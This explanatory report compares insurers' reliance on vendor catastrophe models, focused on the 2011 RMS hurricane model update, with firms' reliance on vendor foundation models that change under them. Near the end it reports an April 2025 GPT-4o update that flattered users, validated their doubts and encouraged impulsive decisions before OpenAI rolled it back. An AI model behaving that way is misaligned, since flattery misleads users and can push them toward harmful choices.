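# Reliance on third-party AI models that users neither understand nor validate

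## Catastrophe models, foundation models and the firms that buy them

Many firms make decisions with models that another company built. An insurer prices hurricane cover with software it bought, and a bank checks loan documents with an AI system that runs on another company's servers. A vendor (called a "provider" in EU law) is a company that builds a model and sells access to it. A deployer is a firm that uses a vendor's AI model in its own work and is responsible for the results. Model risk is the chance of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. The deployer carries that risk even if its staff cannot inspect how the model works and have never tested it on their own cases.

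Property insurers have relied on third-party catastrophe models since the 1990s. These models simulate thousands of possible disasters and estimate what each would cost an insurer. Firms that deploy AI mostly buy foundation models, which are large AI models that vendors train on broad data and sell for many uses, usually over the internet. The two technologies work very differently, but their buyers are in much the same position, and insurance regulators have had about thirty years to work on the problem.

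### From a simulated storm to an insured loss

A catastrophe model estimates the financial loss from a simulated storm in four steps, according to Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology*, the documentation for an open platform for running such models. The first step is to build a catalogue of events. Insurers' records contain too few great disasters to calculate from, so modellers simulate them, often over 10,000 years, and give each event a strength, a path and a probability. Latchman, of the vendor AIR Worldwide, explains in *Quantifying the Risk of Natural Catastrophes* that these are 10,000 versions of the coming year, not a forecast of the next 10,000 years. One simulated year may have no hurricanes and the next may have three.

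The second step calculates the hazard at each place. For a windstorm, this might be the strongest three-second gust at every point on a grid. The model moves the storm forward in short steps of, say, 15 minutes and allows for hills, trees and buildings that slow the wind. The third step estimates damage, using a vulnerability curve to convert gust speed into a damage ratio, which is the cost of repairing a building divided by the cost of rebuilding it. The same wind can damage houses that look identical quite differently, so the model assigns a distribution of ratios to each speed.

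The last step applies the terms of the insurance policy. Suppose a house would cost $400,000 to rebuild and the damage ratio is 10%. Repairs cost $40,000, and after a $10,000 deductible the insurer owes $30,000. The software repeats this calculation for every event and every policy on the insurer's books, producing a table of events and losses.

### Average annual loss and the exceedance probability curve

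Two summaries of that table do most of the work in practice. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), an article from the Casualty Actuarial Society, derives both from five invented hurricanes:

| Event | Yearly probability | Loss ($) | Probability × loss ($) | Chance of a loss this large or larger | Return period (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 5 | 0.3% | 15,000,000 | 45,000 | 0.30% | 333 |
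| Category 4 | 0.6% | 8,000,000 | 48,000 | 0.90% | 111 |
| Category 3 | 1.1% | 5,000,000 | 55,000 | 1.99% | 50 |
| Category 2 | 3.0% | 3,000,000 | 90,000 | 4.93% | 20 |
| Category 1 | 4.0% | 1,000,000 | 40,000 | 8.73% | 11 |

The average annual loss is the mean yearly loss that the model predicts for a set of insured properties. Each event contributes its probability times its loss, and the five contributions add up to $278,000. An insurer that collected less than this each year would expect to lose money in the long run, even before expenses. But this insurer pays nothing in 91 years out of 100, and in the worst year in the table it pays 54 times the average.

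The exceedance probability curve shows that spread. It gives, for each size of loss, the yearly probability of a larger one. To build it, rank the events from the costliest down. The chance that none of the top *i* events happens is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pᵢ), if they occur independently, and one minus that product is the chance of a loss at least as large as the *i*th. The return period is one divided by this chance. (The article also assumes at most one hurricane a year. On that assumption the probabilities would simply add, and the bottom row would read 9.0%; the product is right for storms that strike independently.)

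Insurers and their supervisors often look at the 1-in-250 loss, the loss with a 0.4% chance of being exceeded in a year. Here it is $8 million, because the chance of a larger loss is 0.3%, which is below 0.4%. For a full catalogue, Verisk's *Modeling Fundamentals Combining Loss Metrics* ranks the total losses of 10,000 simulated years and takes the 40th largest, because 40 divided by 10,000 is 0.4%.

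The far end of the curve is highly sensitive to the probabilities assigned to rare storms. Doubling the probability of the Category 5 storm in the table from 0.3% to 0.6% raises the average annual loss by 16%, to $323,000, but raises the 1-in-250 loss from $8 million to $15 million. Experience can hardly show which probability is right, because a century without any such storm has a 74% chance of occurring under the lower figure and a 55% chance under the higher one. An insurer that buys such an estimate is therefore relying on the vendor's scientific judgement.

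### Why insurers bought the models

For some years few insurers wanted that judgement. Karen Clark founded Applied Insurance Research (AIR), the first catastrophe modelling company, in 1987. She told Johnson, for *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew* (2017), that it had about 30 clients when Hurricane Andrew struck south Florida on August 24, 1992. Most insurers worked from past losses, actuarial projections and underwriters' judgement, according to Insurance Journal's *When Andrew Returns* (2026). A broker recalled in Business Insurance's *Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew* (2022) that reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, looked at insured values state by state and had little idea where the buildings stood.

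Within hours of Hurricane Andrew's landfall, AIR estimated that insured losses could reach $13 billion. The industry did not believe it, as Churney and Ma recount in AIR's own newsletter. Insurers' rule of thumb was that a hurricane could cost them at most $7 billion, and they took about nine months to accept the higher figure, according to Insurance & Technology. The final count was $15.5 billion. Eleven insurers became insolvent, according to Verisk's *Twenty-Five Years After Hurricane Andrew, AIR Analyzes the Impact*; PropertyCasualty360's *Through His Eyes* (2012) counts eight, plus subsidiaries that needed a parent company's money to pay their claims. AIR's estimate was too low, but it was far closer than the rule of thumb, and that was enough to sell its model.

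Reinsurers were the first to buy catastrophe models. New companies in Bermuda led the way, as Fortune's *A New Way to Bet on Disasters* (1997) reported, and the insurers that sell policies to households followed. Clark said in Business Insurance's *Cat models moved from sidelines to central underwriting position* that the new clients gave modelling companies the money to add hail, European windstorms and Japanese earthquakes. This partly explains why a few vendors dominate. Meteorologists and engineers spend years building a model, but each sale after the first takes very little extra work, so the vendor with the most clients can afford to build the widest range of models, which attracts more clients.

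Insurers probably keep relying on vendors' catastrophe models because other institutions also use the output, and an insurer that leaves the vendor's numbers unchanged has less to explain. The insurer uses the output to set premiums and decide how much reinsurance to buy, reinsurers use it to price that cover, and rating agencies use it to judge whether the insurer has enough capital. State regulators in the United States see it in requests to raise premiums and in solvency tests. NAIC's *Catastrophe Models (Property)*, a guide from the regulators' national association, records a 2021 discussion of whether insurers need more detailed instructions when they adjust a vendor's model or derive their own from it.

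### How a firm uses a foundation model

Through an interface, the deployer's software sends a message, called the prompt, over the internet to the foundation model on the vendor's servers and receives a reply, usually text, within seconds. If an insurer wants to sort claims letters by urgency, for example, its programmers write standing instructions on what counts as urgent and what form the answer should take, and the software attaches each new letter. Because the vendor did not train the model on this insurer's policies, the insurer will often add retrieval, in which a program searches the insurer's own documents and copies passages that seem relevant into the prompt. The model generates its answer a fragment at a time, choosing each fragment by probabilities it computes from all the text so far, so the same letter can get a different answer on a second run.

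Much of this system belongs to the insurer that deploys it. If the search program fetches last year's policy wording, even a capable model will give a wrong answer, and the insurer can find and fix that fault without the vendor's help.

The insurer's contract with the vendor sets a price, commonly by the volume of text, lists the permitted uses, governs how the insurer's data may be used and limits what the vendor owes if the answers are wrong. Under the usual terms the insurer does not receive the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produced, or the training data. It may get the vendor's test results, but those tests are unlikely to include anything resembling its own claims letters. Some vendors publish their weights, so that a firm can run the model on its own machines, but reading the weights will not tell the firm why the model ranked one letter above another.

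| | Catastrophe model | Foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Usually one kind of disaster in one region | Many tasks, which the deployer chooses |
| Input | A list of properties and policy terms | Free text, documents, images |
| Output | A probability distribution of losses | An answer, usually without a reliable estimate of its error |
| Inner workings | Separate modules that a specialist can describe | Learned weights that even the builders only partly understand |
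| Evidence for a check | Claims data for common events, almost none for extremes | Past cases with known answers, often plentiful for routine work |

### Understanding, validation and the power to challenge

People who complain that a firm uses a "black box" may mean that the firm's staff do not understand how the model works, that nobody has tested it for the firm's purpose, or that the staff know of a fault but cannot get the vendor to correct it. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

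Lack of understanding does harm even when the model is sound. Verisk describes a common error in which users add losses from separate exceedance curves. In its example, a portfolio has a 1-in-5 hurricane loss of $888 million and a 1-in-5 earthquake loss of $215 million. The combined 1-in-5 loss is $888 million, which the user finds by adding the losses within each simulated year and ranking the totals. Adding the two 1-in-5 losses instead gives $1,103 million, which is too high because they fall in different simulated years. Users can, however, safely add average annual losses from different disasters.

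Validation means that people independent of a model's builders test and review whether it is sound and fit for a stated use, since a model may be good at one job and poor at another. Insurers can compare a catastrophe model with measured winds and with their own claims, though Oasis LMF notes that this takes expertise, because weather stations record wind at a standard height while the model calculates it at the surface, and a careless comparison would find errors that do not exist. There are no data for the rarest losses, so experts have to judge whether the model's reasoning is plausible. Validation is often easier for a deployer of AI. The insurer with the claims letters could take 500 old ones, have experienced staff rank them and count how often the model agrees, all without knowing anything about the weights. This would test how well the model sorts letters, but would give little evidence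 of whether it can decide a claim.

Bank supervisors' guidance uses the term "effective challenge" for critical review of a model by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get it changed. Standing is the hardest of these to secure when another firm owns the model. An analyst who finds that a vendor's damage curve exaggerates losses to brick houses can persuade her own employer to adjust the output, but she cannot make the vendor change the curve. Comparing competing models gives her some help. Results vary considerably between developers, and a large gap is a reason to ask questions, though it doesn't show which model is wrong. A firm that deploys a foundation model is one of many thousands of customers, so it will usually have to narrow its own use of the model, add human checks or change vendor.

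### How far firms depend on vendors' AI

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority regularly survey the firms they regulate, which provides a measure of this reliance in British finance. The baseline is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), to which 118 firms replied. Third parties had supplied a third of the firms' AI uses, up from 17% in 2022, and the share was about two thirds in human resources and in risk and compliance. Of the firms, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34% said they understood it completely. The firms attributed their partial understanding largely to using models they had not built themselves. Foundation models then made up 17% of all uses, and firms rated most of those uses as low in importance.

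The successor survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), appeared in October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms took part and 105 completed the full questionnaire. The third-party share of AI systems had risen to 39%. Among systems that firms class as highly material, it had risen from 35% to 53% in two years. Limited transparency into external systems held back adoption at 34% of respondents.

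Only 24% of firms said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on vendors' safety assurances, according to 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times. The 24% does not show a decline from the 34% of 2024, because the earlier question covered all of a firm's AI, including systems built in-house. The figures are self-reported and come from a sample of about 100 firms. They may make the industry look better than it is, since firms that finish a long questionnaire about AI probably pay more attention to the subject than firms that do not. Nearly all of the firms (94%) had a firmwide AI policy or set of principles, DIGIT reports, but only around half monitored their systems continuously or reviewed them periodically.

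The firms also rely on the same few suppliers. In 2024 the top three model vendors accounted for 44% of firms' mentions of model vendors, up from 18% two years earlier. Mentions don't measure spending, so this is only a rough guide to market share. In 2026 the three largest suppliers of cloud services and computing power accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported. A group of public and private bodies that the regulators set up in 2025 is now studying the concentration of model vendors, according to the Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to a parliamentary committee.

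## How one hurricane model update disrupted insurers in 2011

On February 28, 2011, Risk Management Solutions (RMS), one of the three main vendors of catastrophe models, released version 11 of its US hurricane model. Insurers that ran their policies through it commonly saw their estimated losses for the same buildings rise by 20% to 100%. This is version shock, a sudden change in a user's results caused by a vendor's update. The effects spread to capital plans, credit ratings, bonds and prices, and reached even insurers that doubted the new version.

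### New evidence on winds and roofs

RMS had last rebuilt the wind part of its model in 2003 and the damage part in 2006, according to *Implementation of Model change and On Going Issues*, slides from Liberty Mutual Reinsurance, a reinsurer that used the model. The most important change in 2011 concerned how quickly a hurricane weakens after it crosses the coast. Muir-Wood, RMS's chief research officer, explained that records from before 1990 lacked the detail to show this, so the company used weather-prediction models to simulate storms coming ashore. RMS told state regulators that it had simulated more than 1,000 years of landfalls, about 40 times as many storms as the historical record holds (Louisiana Property and Casualty Insurance Commission, *Full Commission Meeting*, 2011). It found that the rate of weakening depended on a storm's size and speed and on the terrain, and the new version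 projected damaging winds further inland.

RMS also analysed $18 billion of insurance claims from 20 years of storms. The most surprising claims came from Hurricane Ike, which struck Texas in 2008. Kistler (2011), in *RMS Version 2011 Atlantic Hurricane Models Update*, told a meeting of actuaries that much of the loss came from the county around Houston, where winds reached only 60 to 90 mph, and that roofs failed at speeds they should have withstood according to engineering principles and building codes. RMS raised its damage estimates for low winds and for commercial buildings. Estimates for Ike had also been too low because, Kistler noted, some clients had undervalued their apartment buildings by as much as 40% to 50%, which a model update could not correct.

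A new storm surge component simulated each storm over its whole life at sea. The old one used a storm's strength at landfall, which would understate the surge from a storm like Hurricane Katrina, which came ashore as a Category 3 storm but with a surge typical of Category 5. Other changes lowered the estimates. Research had shown that the sea surface slows extreme winds differently than modellers had assumed, and correcting this reduced the modelled wind speeds in some coastal areas.

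### Which regions rose and which fell

RMS gave Louisiana's regulators the following estimates of average annual loss for all insured property in six states, before and after the update. The combined figures and the total are sums of RMS's numbers for the two lines of business.

| State | Commercial | Residential | Combined, $ million | Combined change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | +89% | +76% | 1,166 → 2,109 | +81% |
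| Georgia | +85% | +67% | 97 → 168 | +73% |
| Louisiana | +66% | +42% | 703 → 1,058 | +50% |
| Florida | +2% | −11% | 7,405 → 6,969 | −6% |
| Mississippi | −14% | −3% | 270 → 249 | −8% |
| Alabama | −27% | −34% | 335 → 228 | −32% |
| All six | | | 9,976 → 10,781 | +8% |

Total estimated losses for the six states barely changed, because Florida has most of the risk and its estimate fell slightly. The update disrupted insurers mainly by shifting estimated losses between places and types of building.

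These figures do not match RMS's public statement that wind risk had generally increased in all hurricane states, probably because the Louisiana figures assume that hurricanes strike at their long-term average rate. RMS preferred to use near-term rates, introduced in 2006, which assume more frequent storms over the next five years. Jensen's *Understanding the Patterns & Complexity of U.S. Hurricane Model Changes* reproduces RMS results based on those rates, and they show increases in every region. Changing this one setting could therefore change whether the model showed that Florida had become riskier.

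The percentage changes could also be misleading. In Caddo Parish, in Louisiana's far north-west, the estimated yearly hurricane loss rose by 8,402%, but only from almost nothing to 7 cents per $1,000 of insured value. RMS calculated that the total premium would rise by 4% if its other parts came to $1.80. In coastal Cameron Parish, the estimated loss fell by 9%, from $4.28 to $3.88, but was still more than 50 times Caddo's.

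### Typical and extreme changes for individual insurers

An insurer's result depended on the location and type of the buildings it insured. PropertyCasualty360's *Cat Modeling Ingrained in the Industry Embroiled in Controversy* (2011) gives RMS's typical range and an estimate from Karen Clark, the founder of AIR, who by then ran her own consultancy and was a prominent critic of the update. Insurance Journal's *Florida Braces as RMS Model Makes Landfall* (2011) includes the Florida range from RMS's Ryan Ogaard, and Leader's Edge's *A Mighty Wind* (2011) includes estimates from the broker Marsh.

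| Who gave the figure | What it covers | Change in estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| RMS (vendor) | Typical portfolios | +20% to +100% |
| RMS (vendor) | Most companies in Florida | +50% to +70% |
| RMS (vendor) | Extremes among portfolios it tested | about −50% to +350% |
| Marsh (broker) | Typical portfolios | +20% to +100% |
| Marsh (broker) | Texas and the Gulf | +50% to +150% |
| Marsh (broker) | Extremes | −50% to +300% |
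| Karen Clark (critic) | Mid-Atlantic states | +150% |

The extremes deserve little weight because a tiny base can produce a huge percentage change, and RMS told the Louisiana regulators that its chart counted every portfolio equally, however small. Many Florida insurers had deliberately avoided the coast, and Ogaard said those with policies 10 to 50 miles inland saw the largest increases. This helps explain the Florida range, which looks odd beside the small fall in the state's total.

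Insurers had some warning, but much of it was inaccurate for their own portfolios. Shortly before the release, The Insurance Insider's *New model increases Texan PMLs* reported that average annual losses could rise by 25% to 30%. RMS had based its advance figures on a database representing the whole industry's insured property, and no insurer or broker had a copy of the software to test. GC Capital Ideas' *2011 Reinsurance Renewal Rates* (2011), a publication of the broker Guy Carpenter, warned in January that a client's actual change could differ from such guidance by over 100%. By September the broker had found that most users' losses were much higher than the guidance implied, and it called the Florida figures "virtually worthless to most insurers". RMS gave a year of briefings and did more than 130 analyses for individual clients, but according to Kistler's timetable, the client-specific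 reports came in March 2011, after the release.

### AIR's version 12

AIR had released version 12 of its own hurricane model in mid-2010. AIR Worldwide (2010) described changes to nearly every component, based on three years of research and on claims from recent storms, including Ike. AIR said its overall view of US hurricane risk had not changed, though it reported that modeled losses fell by up to 10% for residential property and rose by 10% to 20% for commercial property.

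That average masked large changes. For Florida, new wind calculations lowered expected losses by 14.72% and new damage estimates raised them by 25.91%, but the total rose by only 4.08%, according to Colodny Fass' *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology Approves AIR Worldwide V12 Model* (2010). An insurer with unusually fragile buildings would get more of the increase and less of the offset. Among Guy Carpenter's clients, changes in average annual losses ranged from −21% to +62%. AIR's guidance had indicated double-digit falls in losses for homes in Florida and Texas, but very few clients saw any fall.

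Version 12 also had a software error, so Florida's model reviewers suspended it on October 26, 2010. They approved a corrected version on November 8, according to Colodny Fass' *Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology Approves Revised AIR Model* (2010). The third main vendor, EQECAT, updated its model in 2011, which lowered its hurricane loss estimates by about 15%. The three companies' estimates moved in different directions even though they had studied largely the same storms.

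### From model output to capital

Most insurers avoid exposing more than 20% of their capital to a single catastrophe, according to Banham's *Model Mayhem*. An insurer with $1 billion of capital and a modelled 1-in-250 loss of $180 million would be within its $200 million limit. If a model update raised that loss by 50%, to $270 million, the insurer would be $70 million over the limit even if it had sold no new policies.

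To restore the ratio, the insurer could raise $350 million of new capital, because $270 million is 20% of $1.35 billion. It could instead buy $70 million of extra reinsurance to cover losses between $200 million and $270 million, or reduce its exposure by about 26% across the board. It would need to cancel fewer policies if it chose the ones whose estimates had risen most. Each option costs money or premium income. The insurer could also decide that the update is wrong for its business and adjust the output, but it would then have to persuade its rating agency.

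A 50% increase sounds less alarming than the corresponding change in probability. Liberty Mutual Reinsurance pointed out that when the industry's 1-in-100 loss rose by about 50%, the probability of the old 1-in-100 loss rose by 150%. A simple formula shows how both can be true. Suppose that large losses follow a power law, so that the chance of a loss *L* greater than *x* is

P(L > x) = C × x^(−α)

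where *C* is a constant and the tail exponent α measures how quickly large losses become rare. If the update multiplies every large loss by 1.5, an event now exceeds *x* whenever it would have exceeded *x*/1.5 under the old version. The new probability is therefore

P_new(L > x) = P_old(L > x/1.5) = 1.5^α × P_old(L > x)

With α = 2.26, the exponent that fits the reinsurer's two numbers, the multiplier 1.5^α is 2.5. The old 1-in-100 loss now has a 2.5% chance of being exceeded in a year, which makes it a 1-in-40 loss. This result is sensitive to α. The old 1-in-100 loss becomes a 1-in-54 loss with α = 1.5 and a 1-in-30 loss with α = 3.

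By the same formula, the insurer with $1 billion of capital would have expected a loss above its $200 million limit about once in 317 years before the update and once in 127 years after it. Directors told only that the 1-in-250 loss went up by half may not realise that, on the new estimates, a breach of their limit is two and a half times as likely.

### Ratings and catastrophe bonds

Rating agencies made it difficult for insurers to ignore the update. A.M. Best, which specialises in rating insurers, told Guy Carpenter before the release that it would grant no grace period to companies at risk from the new results. But in June, Kistler reported A.M. Best as saying that higher model output had not caused the downgrade of any company using RMS's models. Ogaard said in Insurance Journal's *P/C Insurers Cautious About Adopting New RMS Hurricane Model* (2011) that the pressure fell mainly on insurers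 whose ratings were already in doubt.

The update affected catastrophe bonds more mechanically, through their credit ratings. Investors in these bonds earn a high rate of interest but lose some or all of their money if a disaster meets an agreed trigger. Standard & Poor's based its ratings on the modelled probability that investors would start to lose money, and its published criteria required a review when a model update significantly changed the results. On April 18 it put 17 bonds on watch for a possible downgrade, according to Insurance Journal's *S&P Puts 17 Cat Bonds on CreditWatch/Negative Due to RMS Model Change* (2011). S&P later gave the number as 16.

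Standard & Poor's had planned to finish reviewing its catastrophe bond ratings by the end of May but took until July. It first used AIR's model as well as RMS's to lower six ratings, most by one notch and two by two notches, and left four unchanged, according to Insurance Journal (2011). It then lowered five of the remaining six by about one notch, bringing the total to 11 of 16, according to Artemis' *S&P downgrades five more catastrophe bonds on hurricane model update*. Standard & Poor's received no new results for two of the bonds, so it downgraded them based on its own estimate of the change.

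Some bonds had terms that allowed for such updates. Montana Re, for example, had to use the latest RMS version whenever it reset the terms of its bond. Standard & Poor's expected to raise one of the lowered ratings after the next reset, presumably because the trigger would then move to fit the new estimates. Meanwhile, new issues slowed to $592 million between April and June, the least active second quarter since 2005. Guy Carpenter blamed the slowdown on the RMS update and the Japanese earthquake of March 2011, which had wiped out a $300 million bond.

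### Reinsurance buying and prices

Higher modelled losses could increase demand for reinsurance while reducing supply, since insurers needed more cover and reinsurers needed more capital to provide it. Pina Albo of Munich Reinsurance America told PropertyCasualty360 that prices for large US property programmes rose 10% or more in June and July, and that version 11 was a significant reason.

It is hard to say how much of the rise the update caused. Natural disasters had cost insurers about $70 billion in the first half of 2011, and Guy Carpenter estimated that this had halved reinsurers' surplus capital, from $20 billion to $10 billion. Whether prices had risen or fallen relative to risk also depended on the model version. Guy Carpenter calculated that US property reinsurance in June and July cost 5% to 10% more per unit of risk as measured by an older RMS version, but 15% less as measured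 by version 11. If both figures cover the same contracts, version 11 had raised measured risk by roughly a quarter, and reinsurers had raised their prices by less than that.

The head of Florida's association of insurance agents said at least six insurers had already stopped taking new business. Insurers could not yet use version 11 to justify higher premiums, because a state commission had to approve it first, but reinsurers and rating agencies could use it without approval. The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, a state-run reinsurer, expected little change in its prices. It combined several models and gave the least weight to those furthest from the others. This protects a fund against one vendor's mistake, but it would also delay the fund's response if that vendor were right before the others.

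Reinsurance prices moved less than predicted in January 2012, when annual contracts came up for renewal and many people expected the new model to have its full effect. Robert Hartwig, president of the Insurance Information Institute, told PropertyCasualty360 that version 11 "wasn't the driving factor that many people thought it would be". Guy Carpenter's *Catastrophe Modeling* (2012) similarly found that prices depended more on reinsurers' willingness to offer cover than on the new model alone. Some reinsurers had probably priced in part of the change already. Liberty Mutual Reinsurance described companies that had long added their own allowance for weaknesses in the old version and could now reduce it.

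### The same buildings and a new estimate

Michael Kerner, who ran Zurich's corporate insurance business in North America, objected that his company had essentially the same exposure as the day before. "Nothing has changed but the model tells me that something has changed," he said. He called the review of the catastrophe bonds silly for the same reason, but said Zurich could not ignore the new results if rating agencies might use them.

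Muir-Wood defended the update, writing that RMS had a responsibility to include new information in its model "whether it increases or decreases risk estimates". When Louisiana's regulators suggested that RMS must have been off by 50% the year before, the company's representatives would not agree that the old version had been wrong. They said that more data and science had changed their view, and that they had not softened the new results to make them easier to accept.

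RMS has the stronger argument in principle. An insurer needs enough capital for the losses it may suffer, and the buildings it insured were as fragile before the Ike claims arrived as after. If a vendor withholds a finding because clients will dislike it, those clients keep selling cover at a price the vendor believes is too low. But Kerner's complaint exposes a fault in how insurers and rating agencies used the old figure. New evidence could change it by half, so it was never precise enough to support a hard limit at 20% of capital.

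Version 11 reproduced Ike's losses better than its predecessor, but this was a weak test of its accuracy because RMS had used the Ike claims to build it. The Louisiana regulators asked how far the model's estimates typically fell from an individual insurer's actual losses, which would have been more informative, and RMS promised to answer in a later document. The team that examined the model for Florida had seen more of it than any client had. Martin Simons, an actuary on that team, concluded that the model "does do a better job", according to Colodny Fass' *New RMS Hurricane Model Approved In Florida*.

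Rival vendors used the update to attack RMS. Ming Lee, AIR's chief executive, told Insurance Journal (2011) that a dramatic change should be a red flag, and that AIR preferred regular updates to a mass revision every five years or so. EQECAT argued that a model should help clients manage volatility, not add to it. Both companies were competing for RMS's clients, and the wide range of results from AIR's version 12 weakens Lee's case. Lee was more convincing when he told insurers to ask what storm frequency a model predicts for Florida compared with New England, or who has reviewed it, and when he urged rating agencies to stop asking for a single 1-in-100 or 1-in-250 figure.

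Clark went further and questioned whether any update should have so much influence. "A model update does not necessarily mean a better model," she said, because a model's parts depend on one another, and fixing one can damage another. She wanted insurers to work with ranges and set their own benchmarks from large loss scenarios they could understand. Her consultancy stood to gain from this advice, but the advice was reasonable given how much the three vendors disagreed. An insurer that uses a range still has to decide how much capital to hold.

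### How insurers took up the new version

Few insurers just replaced the old numbers with the new ones. Many started with parallel runs, which put the same policies through two versions or two vendors' models and compare the results. XL Insurance ran its portfolio through version 11 and its internal models and saw no impact. Other companies found a large gap and then used change analysis to find out which part of the update caused it.

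This comparison works only if the portfolio stays fixed. RMS had updated its database of insured buildings as well as the model, and changing both at once would mix up their effects. For Louisiana, it therefore also created an artificial portfolio with one identical imaginary house in every postal code and ran it through both versions, so any difference had to come from the model. An insurer can run its own policies through both versions in the same way, then switch individual model features on and off. If most of the increase comes from storm surge, for example, the insurer can check whether it has recorded the height of its coastal buildings correctly before it buys more reinsurance.

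Change analysis often led insurers to adjust the output. Guy Carpenter reported that by June 2012 many had rejected RMS's default assumption about how much flood damage insurers would pay for under wind policies. Others used long-run hurricane frequencies instead of near-term ones or averaged the two, and a growing number blended results from different vendors. Reinsurers also made many adjustments and generally did not use version 11 with every feature switched on. For the first time, Guy Carpenter advised clients against some of a vendor's recommended settings. Rating agencies accepted such choices if the insurer could document its reasons, and Lloyd's of London was by then asking its insurers to validate the models they used.

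These adjustments make it hard to say how many firms really adopted the update. Kistler claimed that 90% of RMS's clients had adopted it by October 2011, but a client could count as an adopter while overriding the assumptions that mattered most. RMS promised a "no surprises" approach to future releases, and it also promised tools that would let clients test alternative assumptions.

Phased adoption gave insurers time to do this work. A company might keep the old version for pricing while it tested the new one, or blend the two versions' estimates and shift the weights over several renewals. But the insurer with a $200 million limit would still report $225 million if it weighted the old and new estimates equally, and would have to act. Some companies delayed partly because they had built their monitoring reports and their underwriters' pricing tools around RMS's output and could not change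 everything at once.

Insurers also had a less respectable reason to delay, which was to put off higher loss estimates. Liberty Mutual Reinsurance put the usual breaking-in period at one to two years for a model that raises loss estimates, but described the adoption of one that lowers them as immediate. An insurer that follows this pattern will tend to hold too little capital, even if every update is an improvement, because it acts on lower estimates sooner than on higher ones. It could avoid this bias by setting its timetable for testing and adoption before it sees whether the estimates have risen or fallen.

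## How updates to a foundation model change a deployer's results

An insurer that doubted RMS version 11 could keep running the old version while it tested the new one. A deployer of AI has less control, because a foundation model usually runs on the vendor's servers and the vendor decides which model each name refers to. Many vendors offer a pinned version, a dated release that they promise not to change while it remains available. A deployer whose software requests "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" should get the same model every time. If the software instead requests an alias, such as a name ending in "latest", the vendor can point that alias to a newer model. Digital Matters' *How to Pin AI Model Versions So Your CMS Plugins Keep Working* (2026) explains what can change when this happens.

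Five kinds of change on the vendor's side can alter a deployer's results:

| Change | What the deployer notices | Does a pinned version help? |
|---|---|---|
| New version under a new name | An announcement and a choice | Yes, until the vendor retires it |
| Different model behind the same name | Perhaps nothing | Yes, if the vendor keeps its promise |
| Fault in how the vendor runs the model | Worse answers, often intermittently | No |
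| Retirement | A notice, then errors or an automatic replacement | No |
| Loss of access | Refused requests, though the model may still serve others | No |

### New versions with new habits

A new version of a model can be better on average and still worsen the results of a system built around the old one. When Anthropic prepared to release Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it found the model much wordier than its predecessor, so it added a line to the standing instructions of Claude Code, its programming tool, limiting most final answers to 100 words. Weeks of internal tests showed no harm. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the instructions to measure each one's effect, and one test showed a 3% drop for both the new model and the old. It withdrew the line after four days, according to its report *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.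 Anthropic had misjudged how one sentence would affect its own model, so deployers should expect to retest their prompts whenever they change versions.

Some updates cause error messages, which are easier to notice than wrong answers. From Claude 4.7 onwards, Anthropic's models reject any request that changes the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its words (Anthropic's *Model deprecations*). A deployer that had set a low temperature to make answers more repeatable gets an error when it switches to one of these models.

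The best-known study of differences between versions is now three years old. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one task, the models were given 500 prime and 500 non-prime numbers and had to say whether each was prime.

| Accuracy on prime numbers | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
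| GPT-4, told to reason step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4, asked only for an answer | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| GPT-3.5, told to reason step by step | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5, asked only for an answer | 50.5% | 60.4% |

On another arithmetic task, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and 67.6% of its answers changed. But GPT-4 got better at questions that require combining several facts, while GPT-3.5 got worse at them.

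Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, replied that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, not its ability. The study's figures partly support them. The June version classified 98.7% of the numbers as composite (the paper gives 99.7%, having added 49.9% and 48.8% incorrectly), and a model that does this will score about 50% on a list that is half primes, however good its arithmetic is. The June version also stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. Most of the fall in accuracy came from the missing reasoning, since the March version also did much worse without it. A deployer's results get worse either way, but the cause suggests rewriting the prompt before looking for another vendor.

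### Different models behind the same name

On May 6, 2025, Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and redirected the dated name of the March 25 preview to the new model. Kilpatrick (2025) told developers in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* that "no action is required to use the improved model". Software that requested the March release now received the May one, without an error message. The post was the only warning, and firms could not decline the switch.

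Some developers soon complained in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's forum. One said the update had broken a system for comparing legal texts that had taken a long time to build. Another reported that internal tests were failing in many cases, though a third user thought the new model followed instructions better. The complaints are anecdotes from people with a grievance, but one developer also reported a useful experiment. The developer's group sent the same requests to several dated model names on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed, and compared the answers. They found that the March model was still available there under its own name. Google was therefore offering two models under one dated name, depending on which of its services the customer used.

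Google had labelled the model a preview, and a poster in *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering* conceded that Google's preview policy technically allowed the redirect. Google later redirected the May version too, according to a reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*.

OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. It expected the effect to be subtle and did not announce the change in advance. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model had liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released the update. It began restoring the previous version on April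 28, which took about a day.

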